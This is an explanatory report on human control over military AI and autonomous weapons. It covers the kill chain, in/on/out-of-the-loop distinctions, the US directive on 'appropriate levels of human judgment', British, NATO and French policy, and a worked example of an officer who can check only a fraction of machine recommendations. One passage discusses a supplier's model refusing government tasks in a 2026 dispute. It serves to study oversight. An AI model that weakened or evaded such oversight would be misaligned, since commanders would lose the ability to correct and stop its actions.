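# Human control in military human-machine teams and its lessons for AI oversight

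## What a human-machine team is and what it means for people to stay in charge

A human-machine team is a group of people and automated or AI systems that divide one task between them. In armed forces, the task may be bomb disposal, planning, or finding and striking a target, which causes most of the argument. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a guide for British and American policymakers, defines teaming by a feedback loop in which the person's instructions limit what the machine does and the machine's output changes what the person does next. By this definition, an artillery piece is only a tool, because the gunner knows roughly what it will do and it produces no information that the gunner has to take into account. A drone that classifies targets by itself does produce such information.

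The guide uses "teaming" for physical tasks and "collaboration" for mental ones such as planning. A strike involves both, so a broader meaning of "teaming" that covers both is more useful here. Full autonomy is different because people only design the system and start it.

The argument for dividing work between people and machines is that they are good at different things. Kaushal and colleagues say people are better at tasks that depend on context and creativity, and machines at tasks that need speed, precision, endless repetition or processing very large amounts of data. They advise militaries to delegate as much as possible to machines and have people work at the limits of what machines can do. Armed forces that follow this advice also promise that people will stay in charge, but whether they can keep that promise depends on which parts of the task people still do.

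### One strike, from detection to assessment

Suppose that a truck-mounted missile launcher appears where nobody expected one. The United States Air Force calls an attack on it dynamic targeting, to distinguish it from deliberate targeting, which staffs plan three or four days ahead. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. (These are the steps as they stood before a revision of 1 May 2026, which, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), took in recent changes to dynamic targeting.)

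Machines can take part in nearly every step of targeting. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists functions that a weapon may automate while an operator still selects the target. These include acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, alerting the operator to them, ranking the selected targets, timing the shot and homing in on the target.

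Finding the launcher means detecting something that might be one. Software can search hours of video and radar returns and flag a likely shape. Before that, people decide where the sensors should look and which kinds of target matter most. Under the doctrine, commanders should anticipate results rather than simply ask for unfocused detection.

Identification comes next, in the steps that the Air Force calls fix and track. Software can combine data from several sensors, match the vehicle to a known type, compute its position and follow it down the road. If the sensors lose the vehicle, the team may have to identify it again. The doctrine distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, what type it is, and, where possible, what it intends. A machine can do much of the first two, but a person usually has to judge intent, which depends more on context.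 A person must also accept the whole identification, because without it there is no valid target.

The "target" step contains both the recommendation and the approval. Software can match available aircraft and munitions to the launcher, estimate the damage to nearby buildings, check the location against the no-strike list and rank the options. People have to decide whether the strike still serves the commander's objectives, whether it fits the rules of engagement, and whether the law of war permits it, which includes weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. This can be the longest of the six steps. It is also the one a hurried staff will try to shorten, by running its parts in parallel with the other steps, because the whole sequence may have to fit into minutes.

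The phrase "a human decides" can refer to people at several levels of command. The joint force commander can delegate approval authority to the air commander, who can pass it down to the chief of the combat operations division or, with set criteria for weapon release, to an aircrew. For some sensitive targets, the authority stays above the joint force commander. The general advice in the U.S. Air Force publication is to place the authority wherever people have the best information.

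In the engagement step, someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order, which the weapon's operator has to receive and understand. The munition may then steer itself. In the final step, assessment, sensors record the result, software can compare images from before and after, and people judge whether the strike worked and whether to attack again.

By the time the approving officer sees a launcher, software may have picked it out of thousands of objects, identified it, and ranked ways to destroy it. The officer is then judging an analysis done largely by a machine. Their formal powers don't show how much of that analysis they could have reproduced or challenged.

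### In, on and out of the loop

Debate about who does what in this sequence usually relies on three phrases, which the U.S. Air Force describes in Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself but a person can veto its actions. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The note does not endorse these terms as policy, and it has limited authority itself, since the *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), a guide to the service's publications, lists it as emerging doctrine.

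The practical difference between "in" and "on" the loop is that when a distracted operator does nothing, the strike goes ahead if they are on the loop but not if they are in it.

The phrases are less helpful for describing a whole weapon, because a person can be in the loop at one step and out of it at the next. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the drones could also adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, pick out and prioritize targets with onboard vision, and detonate on their own. If a drone lost its signal, the operator who had been in the loop for the selection was out of it for the last stretch of flight.

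An observer cannot tell from the hardware whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out an entire mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort, which puts that person in the loop. A change of procedure could take the person out of the loop again without any change to the hardware. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is also hard to classify from outside. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes.

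### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person activates it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The Israeli Harpy drone arguably met this definition in the early 1990s. After people decide to launch it, the drone detects enemy radar emitters, selects which one to hit and destroys it.

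A decision-support system recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person. Scale AI, an American company, has described AI agents that would synthesize incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. Agents used this way are decision support, however sophisticated their planning, because nothing happens until a commander chooses. The company's wider idea of "agentic warfare" also has such agents carrying out multi-step actions, which makes them harder to classify as decision support.

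A human may be able to stop an autonomous weapon, though people often assume otherwise. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even when an operator is watching and can override it. It calls a weapon with such an operator "operator-supervised" and requires a design that lets the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." This is roughly what people mean by a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

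It is also a mistake to treat decision support as harmless. A program that recommends the wrong building as a target can lead to the same explosion as a drone that selects the wrong building itself. With the program, a person has a chance to prevent the explosion, but how useful that chance is depends on the conditions in which the person works. Just Security points to the war in Iran, where AI already automates or advises on parts of the kill chain before and after weapons fire.

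### Law, policy and doctrine

Promises of human control also differ in how firmly they bind. Law includes treaties, the customary rules of war and national statutes, and a defence ministry cannot set it aside at will. Policy is a government's orders to its own people. It binds them, but the government can rewrite it. Doctrine is a military service's authoritative guidance on how to fight, which commanders apply with judgment.

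Military policy can forbid attacks that the law allows. The no-strike list, for example, names places and objects that forces should not attack. A comment printed with NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) points out that some entries may be listed for policy reasons alone, so not every attack on a listed entity violates the law. An officer who struck a site listed only for policy reasons could be guilty of disobedience without having broken the law of war.

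Directive 3000.09, a US policy, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is central to the American position, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write it into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the draft goes into more detail about what systems must provide: supervision by operators, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected targets. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

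However, a committee draft is not binding. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put robust guardrails into that year's defence bill. Policy can change faster than legislation, and in any direction. In mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon, without needing a vote in Congress, to review and update the directive within 90 days.

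A rule can also cover one system but not a similar one. The 2023 directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that cues targets inside a weapon therefore falls under it, while a program doing much the same job on a headquarters computer may not. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the directive covers AI that proposes courses of action. The law of war still governs any strike that follows from such a program's advice, and the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from personnel who use AI. But the directive's design requirements for weapons, such as an interface that trained operators can readily understand, would not apply to the program.

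### Authority, practical influence and responsibility

Official wordings on human control are hard to compare because they require different things. One text requires a person to make the final decision, another requires a working off-switch, and a third requires someone to be accountable for the result. "Human dominance", as used here, combines all three: a person has the authority to decide, can in practice change the outcome, and is accountable for it. This definition is meant for comparing the official wordings. It is not an official standard, and the governments concerned have not agreed to it.

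Authority comes from law and the chain of command, and an order can confer it. An institution can also assign responsibility on paper, though an inquiry or a court may have to enforce it later. But no order can give a person practical influence. For that, the person needs enough time, information that does not come only from the system under review, and a way to stop the action before it causes harm.

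Suppose every strike that a decision-support system recommends needs an officer's approval. The system sends her 60 recommendations in an hour, and 6 of them are wrong. A proper check takes ten minutes and always exposes an error if there is one. She has time to check only 6 of the 60, and she approves the rest unchecked because refusing them would halt the operation. If she picks her 6 at random, she will catch 0.6 of the errors on average, and the other 5.4 bad strikes will go ahead with her approval.

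She has full authority, because no strike can proceed without her, and full responsibility, because her name is on every approval and an inquiry will start with her. But she has hardly more influence over most of the outcomes than automatic approval would. The example also assumes that she checks as carefully as time allows. Automation bias, the habit of relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, could reduce her influence further. Civilian research on scalable oversight starts from a related difficulty. It seeks ways for limited human supervision to guide AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided.

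This officer is formally a human in the loop, the strictest of the three arrangements. But an operator on the loop who watches a single defensive gun, understands its display and can switch it off in time may have more practical influence than she does.

People can also influence a decision without being given authority over it. An engineer chose the minimum confidence level at which the software shows the officer a recommendation. A lower threshold might have sent her 200 recommendations, and a higher one 10, few enough that she could have checked more than half. The engineer has no power to order a strike and may never appear in the inquiry, but that setting affected which buildings were hit more than most of the officer's approvals did.

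## The United States standard: appropriate levels of human judgment

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. No other country had published such a detailed policy at the time, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty that would ban some of these weapons. The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2017 without substantive change and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", Inside Defense reported. The only change to the central sentence was from "shall" to "will", which an official attributed to the department's style guide.

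The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a rule about weapon design, which obliges engineers and buyers to make that judgment possible. The rule covers commanders as well as operators, so the judgment may come from someone who approved the mission hours earlier and a long way off. A separate clause requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon to act "with appropriate care" and within the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

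Several other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Its interface must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

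Testers must use realistic conditions, including adversaries who adapt, and look for unanticipated behavior. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that they can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. After later software changes, they must check that critical safety features still work. These requirements are meant to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", but states that it does not mean never engaging targets.

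### Three categories and a senior review

How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends mainly on who selects the target. Operator-supervised weapons are a subcategory of autonomous weapons, so there are two main categories.

| Category | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects an individual target or a specific target group | Not required |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | The weapon selects, and an operator can stop it in time | Required, except for some defensive uses and for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
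| Autonomous, without such supervision | The weapon selects | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends heavily on the meaning of "specific target group". The Department of Defense gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not count, nor does a type, such as one model of tank. An operator who selects "those six tanks" is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who selects "any tank of this model" has left the machine to select the targets.

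The boundary is less clear once the targets move. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, or whether the operator's selection lapsed when the formation broke up.

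Homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch can also count as semi-autonomous, even though the operator can do nothing once the missile is in the air. They qualify if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Their classification therefore depends on tactics as much as on the missile.

An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must pass two reviews. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. In the first review, the officials examine the design and test plans, including how the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to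 people and things that are not targets. By the second review, the services must have demonstrated that the interface, doctrine and training let people exercise appropriate judgment.

The exemptions mostly concern defense. An operator-supervised weapon needs no senior review if it protects a base or a crewed ship from incoming missiles and other equipment in an attack too fast or too large to handle otherwise. Supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels against equipment are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons "in cases of urgent military need".

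It is hard to tell how much the review has constrained anyone. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. If so, outsiders can't tell whether the armed forces had avoided weapons that need review or had classified their weapons so as not to need it. At a briefing in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual systems.

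The directive also excludes some classes of weapon, including mines and munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire. It binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. It also does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon outright, including weapons that select people as targets.

The directive's testing rules apply to weapons however the Pentagon buys them. Other software can be bought through the software acquisition pathway, a route for programs that developers update continually. The directive does not require an office that buys a planning or target-recommendation program this way to write a plan for human oversight. A team could follow every rule in the directive and still give the officer who receives 60 recommendations an hour a tool without anyone having assessed how many she could check.

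### Why "judgment" and not "control"

American diplomats have repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international talks on autonomous weapons, and the 2023 revision removed it in several places. The 2012 text, for example, had included a warning about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official said at the briefing that the word was removed for technical accuracy, and because people kept asking what "control" meant and how it differed from "judgment". The word remains in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which requires that the operator keep control over the decision to select targets.

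Judgment and control differ partly in timing. A person can exercise judgment before launch, by deciding that the target area, the munition and the risk to civilians are acceptable. Control suggests that the person can still affect what happens after launch. Armed forces have long used missiles that nobody can steer or recall. A strict requirement of control up to the moment of impact would rule out many of them, but a requirement of judgment would not.

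Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental act and the physical one. The distinction matters because someone may correctly judge that an attack has become wrong but have no means of stopping it. In the terms used here, that person has lost practical influence over the outcome. The directive only partly addresses this problem. It requires working deactivation procedures, but an autonomous weapon can pass review even if no operator can intervene after launch.

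This also explains why no one has to approve each engagement. An autonomous weapon is by definition one that engages targets without further input, and the policy is to examine such weapons, not to forbid them. The reason for not requiring approval is clearest in defense. If thirty missiles will reach a ship within a minute, an officer who had to approve each interception would have two seconds for each. Her approvals would add delay and very little judgment. The argument applies less clearly to attack, where a commander can more often wait, and the directive reflects this difference by requiring senior review of offensive autonomous weapons.

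Just Security knew of no reports that US forces had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but it also knew of no Pentagon statement denying this.

### Letting tolerance for error set the level

The Air Force's Doctrine Note 25-1 has less authority than the directive but gives more detail on what "appropriate" might mean. It ties the level of human judgment to the tolerance for error, so the more serious a mistake would be, the more of the task people have to judge and the less the machine can do by itself.

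Arithmetic makes the rule more exact. Suppose software misidentifies 1 target in 100, and the commander will tolerate 1 wrong strike for every 1,000 targets the software proposes. Human reviewers then have to catch at least 90 percent of the errors. In general, if the machine errs at rate *p* and the commander tolerates rate *t*, the reviewers must catch a share of at least 1 − *t*/*p*. The officer who could check only 6 of her 60 recommendations would catch 10 percent of the errors on average, far below the required 90 percent, even if she judged all six correctly.

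If the software improves until it errs only once in 2,000 targets, it meets the commander's tolerance and the formula requires no human review. A rule based only on error can therefore justify removing people from a decision, and it does not settle whether someone should be held accountable for a death regardless of how accurate the machine was.

It also relies on numbers that may be wrong. Testers measure *p* on a range, while an enemy will try to raise it in battle with decoys and jamming. The commander chooses *t*, perhaps under pressure to strike quickly. The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on their workload and how much they trust the software. The directive's testing rules help with *p*, but much less with *t* and the share of errors caught.

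### A munition sent to search for radars

Suppose a commander wants to clear a path for aircraft and launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It has two hours to search a 20-by-20-kilometer area for one type of air-defense radar. It will attack the first one it finds, and nobody can recall it.

Under the directive's definitions, the munition is autonomous because it selects which radar to hit. A planner might argue that it is semi-autonomous because a person chose the area and the kind of target. But "radars of this type" is a type of target, which the directive excludes from the meaning of a specific target group, and limiting the search to a chosen area does not change that. If reconnaissance had found three radars of one battery and an operator had selected those three, the same munition on the same flight could have counted as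 semi-autonomous and skipped the senior review.

Adding a radio link that lets an operator call off the dive would make the weapon operator-supervised. It would usually still need review, because the exemptions are for defense and this is an attack. But one exemption covers supervised weapons that engage equipment to defend drones, and unlike the exemption for bases and crewed ships, it does not mention local defense or an attack in progress. If the aircraft following the weapon were drones, someone could argue that destroying the radar defends them.

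If the munition went to review, the reviewers would want to know whether it stays inside the box and within the two hours, whether it can tell this radar from others, and what it does when the identification is uncertain. They would also want evidence that the commander could make an informed decision before launch, based, for example, on recent intelligence that the box holds no airport or weather radar with similar emissions and no housing close to where the enemy usually parks its launchers. A commander who launches with that information has exercised judgment over the use of force, and the munition can plausibly satisfy the directive even though no person ever sees the radar it destroys.

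Suppose the enemy drives the radar into a hospital car park an hour after launch. The commander's judgment was sound at launch, but the commander would have refused this strike and is not consulted again. The munition is still within its permitted area and time limit, so those limits do not require it to break off the attack. Whether it holds back depends on whether its designers gave it any way to recognize the hospital.

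The Air Force rule requires different levels of human judgment in different places. Over an empty desert, the worst likely mistake is a wasted munition, so a decision at launch seems enough. Near a city, a mistake could kill patients, so the rule requires either an operator who confirms the target or a different weapon. This is sensible, and more useful than the word "appropriate" alone. But failing to strike is also a dangerous error, because a surviving radar may help shoot down an aircrew. A commander who gives that risk great weight can raise the tolerance for wrong strikes, and so require less human judgment near the city than the rule seemed to.

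The directive limits this by requiring a new review of a modified weapon if its intended environment or targets differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Combatant commanders must also use weapons in line with their testing and approval. For example, they could not use a munition approved only for deserts in a suburb without further approval.

### The argument over "appropriate"

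Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. The United States defends the vagueness as deliberate. In a 2016 statement that Just Security describes, the US mission to the United Nations said that the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment and function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

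The defense is a good answer to the demand for one fixed level, since any rule loose enough to let a ship's missile defense work would permit the radar hunter to do almost anything near a city. But that is no reason for the Pentagon not to publish different levels for different kinds of weapon, or at least the reasoning behind its approvals. Courts apply standards that are just as open-ended, such as "reasonable care", and these become more specific as judges publish decisions that later parties can cite. Senior reviews could make "appropriate" more specific in the same way if outsiders could read some of them.

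Critics prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but "meaningful" needs defining as much as "appropriate" does. Human Rights Watch does pair the phrase with prohibitions on weapons that by their nature lack such control and on autonomous weapons that target people. These prohibitions would settle some cases without any argument about levels of control.

Some of the group's other complaints are about wording. The 2012 procedures were meant to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimize failures, while the 2023 procedures are meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that they are. The new wording is weaker, but no test program can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an inventive enemy. The group also worries that the new definition of an unintended engagement covers only force against unintended targets and not other unintended harm. That seems overstated, because the definition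 still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

### Who sets the limits: the events of 2026

In February 2026 the argument shifted from what the standard means to who may set it. The Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other matters. The directive permits such weapons after review. A supplier that refuses to let its model control them therefore sets a stricter limit than the government does, and the directive does not provide for limits set by suppliers.

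The presidential order that followed on 5 June favoured the government on this question. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

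The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), takes this to mean ending contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The order's wording is somewhat narrower. A contract clause forbidding a use does not disable anything, while a model that refuses the task, or a company that cuts off access, might well count as preventing use. How much say suppliers keep will depend on how agencies treat contractual limits.

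The government has a good argument for final authority over how a model is used. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work when the fighting starts. The argument is weaker on technical reliability. The company that trained a model may know better than its customer where it fails, and its warning that the model is unfit to select targets is evidence about the error rate, whatever the company's motives. The government could take final authority and still require its reviewers to consider that evidence.

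The order's deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 was 3 September, and the Pentagon must review the directive every year after that. The new text should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The order also calls for systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The definition does not specify that a person does the monitoring, and the order does not mention human judgment.

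A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked for safeguards if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. As of early December, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, and some of the policy may stay secret because the order also provides for a classified annex. Outsiders can still examine only the January 2023 text.

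The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would prevent a president from changing the standard by order, and would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. It would also write the existing review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which would supply some of the missing evidence about what counts as "appropriate." The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it gives much of the checking to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association points out. The draft would ban AI from nuclear launch decisions but not from choosing the weapons' targets.

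The bill then stalled in the Senate, where a motion to move toward debating it failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212, with an unrelated and contested voting law attached. An early House draft had included a section on updating the policy for autonomous systems. There is no sign that either version had become law by early December.

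Pentagon planning from late November supports the same conclusion. On 30 September, Hegseth announced that he wanted an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters under a four-star officer for the military's scattered drone programs. Congress must authorize a new combatant command by statute, and the Senate draft would do so. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that still allowed for the chance that Congress would not act, in which case the secretary could delegate the powers he already has. The memo calls for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to reach initial capability by 1 October. Funding is another obstacle. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October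 that the start-up funds were to come from a bill whose passage was in doubt.

The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and at scale and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that losses should cost the enemy more than they cost the United States. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", which could include developing and buying its own weapons. The directive makes the military departments, the defense agencies and one existing combatant command, Special Operations Command, responsible for designing autonomous weapons so that people can exercise judgment. As a combatant command, the new headquarters would have to use these weapons within their approvals, but the directive would not expressly make its commander responsible for designing them this way unless the Pentagon adds it to that list.

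## Meaningful human control in Britain, NATO, France and the United Nations talks

"Meaningful human control" began as a campaign phrase. In early 2013 a British minister told Parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. Article 36, a small British group that works to limit the harm weapons do, asked what kind of control would count. It published its paper in April 2013, the same month a coalition of non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London.

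Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the reasoning behind "meaningful human control" in a 2016 briefing for Article 36. They started from two cases they expected nearly everyone to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer signals, without clearly understanding what is going on. If the second case is also unacceptable, a person's presence is not enough, and "meaningful" refers to whatever that person lacks. Moyes's list of what the person needs included predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, and enough time to judge and act. He also wanted someone to be accountable afterwards.

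Diplomats took up the phrase "meaningful human control" at the first United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014. It suited them partly because a government could support it without saying which weapons it would give up.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives the most developed account of what "meaningful" requires. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control their actions, in the sense that matters for blame, when the actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. The paper applies this idea to whole systems of people and machines and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

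Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however much software lies between the people and the effect. If the circumstances were different and there were a good reason not to strike, the system would have to hold back.

The designers of the loitering munition described earlier, which searches a 20-by-20-kilometer area for radars, could give it a map of hospitals and program it to break off any attack within 300 meters of one. If the enemy then drove a radar into a hospital car park, the munition would not attack it, even with nobody watching. The commander's reason for sparing the hospital would have changed what the munition does, so the munition would meet the condition for this particular reason. Without the map, it would fail the condition, because it would destroy the radar in the car park just as it would in an empty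 field.

No designer can anticipate every reason, so a system tracks some reasons and misses others. The reasons can also conflict. A commander may want the radar destroyed almost regardless of the consequences, while the law protects the patients. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later placed such reasons on a scale from an operator's immediate intentions to the standing norms of a society. The scale makes the conflict easier to describe, but someone still has to decide which reasons engineers should build into the system.

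Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that people may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects.

A commander meets this condition if she has trained on the munition, knows from tests that it mistakes some weather radars for military ones, checks the area for weather stations and signs the launch order knowing that she will answer for a mistake. Suppose instead that a contractor retrains the recognition software and sends it out overnight without telling the unit what has changed. The engineers know that the new version makes more errors among tall buildings, but they believe the unit is fighting in open desert. The officer who launches the munition knows there is a town below but has no way to learn about the errors. Together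 they have all the relevant knowledge, but nobody is in a position to see what is about to happen. If the contractor had sent a warning that the officer didn't bother to read, the condition could still hold, because she would have been able to understand.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. A soldier who lays an old-fashioned landmine knows exactly what it does and that he may have to answer for it, so the mine meets the tracing condition. But it fails the tracking condition because it reacts to weight, and a child can set it off as easily as an enemy soldier can.

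Neither condition requires a human in the loop. On this account, a weapon may be under meaningful human control even if nobody can recall it, and requiring an officer's approval before it fires does not guarantee that control.

### Britain: control without a list

The British Ministry of Defence also uses the phrase broadly in its own policy. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise the system live or set its operating limits in advance. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defenses may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react.

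Britain therefore uses the term "control" where the United States uses "judgment", but the two policies treat many weapons alike. A British commander could argue that choosing the area, time limit and type of radar amounts to control over the loitering munition.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, turns the policy into instructions for defense staff. It bases British policy on meaningful human control, which it connects to human responsibility and accountability. It doesn't list acceptable or forbidden systems. The ministry argues that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, so the same concept could comply or not depending on choices that engineers and commanders make at any point in its life. The ministry accepts that a concept might be impossible to deliver safely and ethically,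 but thinks it much more likely that a team could modify it until it complied.

This reasoning has some merit, since a list that banned "drones that select targets" would catch a ship's defensive system and miss a targeting program that overwhelms the officers who use it. But without a list, nobody can rule out a proposed weapon in advance. That decision is left to the assessment of each project, and the senior officers whom the ministry makes responsible for AI ethics work inside the organizations that want the systems. The ministry also calls much of the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools for meeting it are still in development. A team that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how it will comply.

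### NATO's design requirements and France's dividing line

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in October 2021, do not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the closest to human control, calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. The principle of responsibility and accountability calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", words the Pentagon had used in its own AI principles the year before.

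NATO's research organization set up a group, HFM-330, to study how engineers could design for meaningful human control. Under a working definition from this research, people have such control when they can make informed choices in enough time to influence an AI-based system, so as to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. A test team can measure each part of this definition by recording how much time an operator has, what the operator knows, and how often an intervention changes the result.

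Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues developed this approach in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). They treat control as a goal for every phase of analysis, design and evaluation, and as a property of the whole team over time. Several people can share control, some by setting limits before a mission and others by intervening during it. Under their approach, the workload of the officer with 60 recommendations an hour would be a design fault that engineers should find in simulation. The engineers might then slow the queue, add reviewers or require a second source of information for every target.

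Spreading control over many people and many months can weaken it, because each person can assume that someone else has it. A designer may count on the operator to catch errors, while the operator trusts that the designer removed them. Tracing is a useful check because it requires at least one person who understands enough of the whole.

France instead distinguishes between fully and partly autonomous weapons. In 2019 Florence Parly, then defense minister, said that France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped human control. In April 2021 the ministry's ethics committee defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework and can decide to act without any assessment of the situation by military command. The committee advised France to renounce such weapons. It accepted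 partly autonomous ones, which can identify and engage targets by themselves if commanders have set the rules and limits and approve any change to them.

The French line is clearer than the British test, but it excludes only weapons with a very high degree of autonomy. The radar-hunting munition, autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, is only partly autonomous in the French scheme, since a commander chose its area, time limit and targets. Few armies would want a weapon that rewrites its own rules of engagement, so France gives up little by renouncing it. An earlier British definition had a similar problem, because it required an autonomous system to be capable of understanding higher-level intent. A House of Lords committee criticized that definition in 2018 as out of step with most other governments'.

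### The United Nations talks

The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised his draft after each round.

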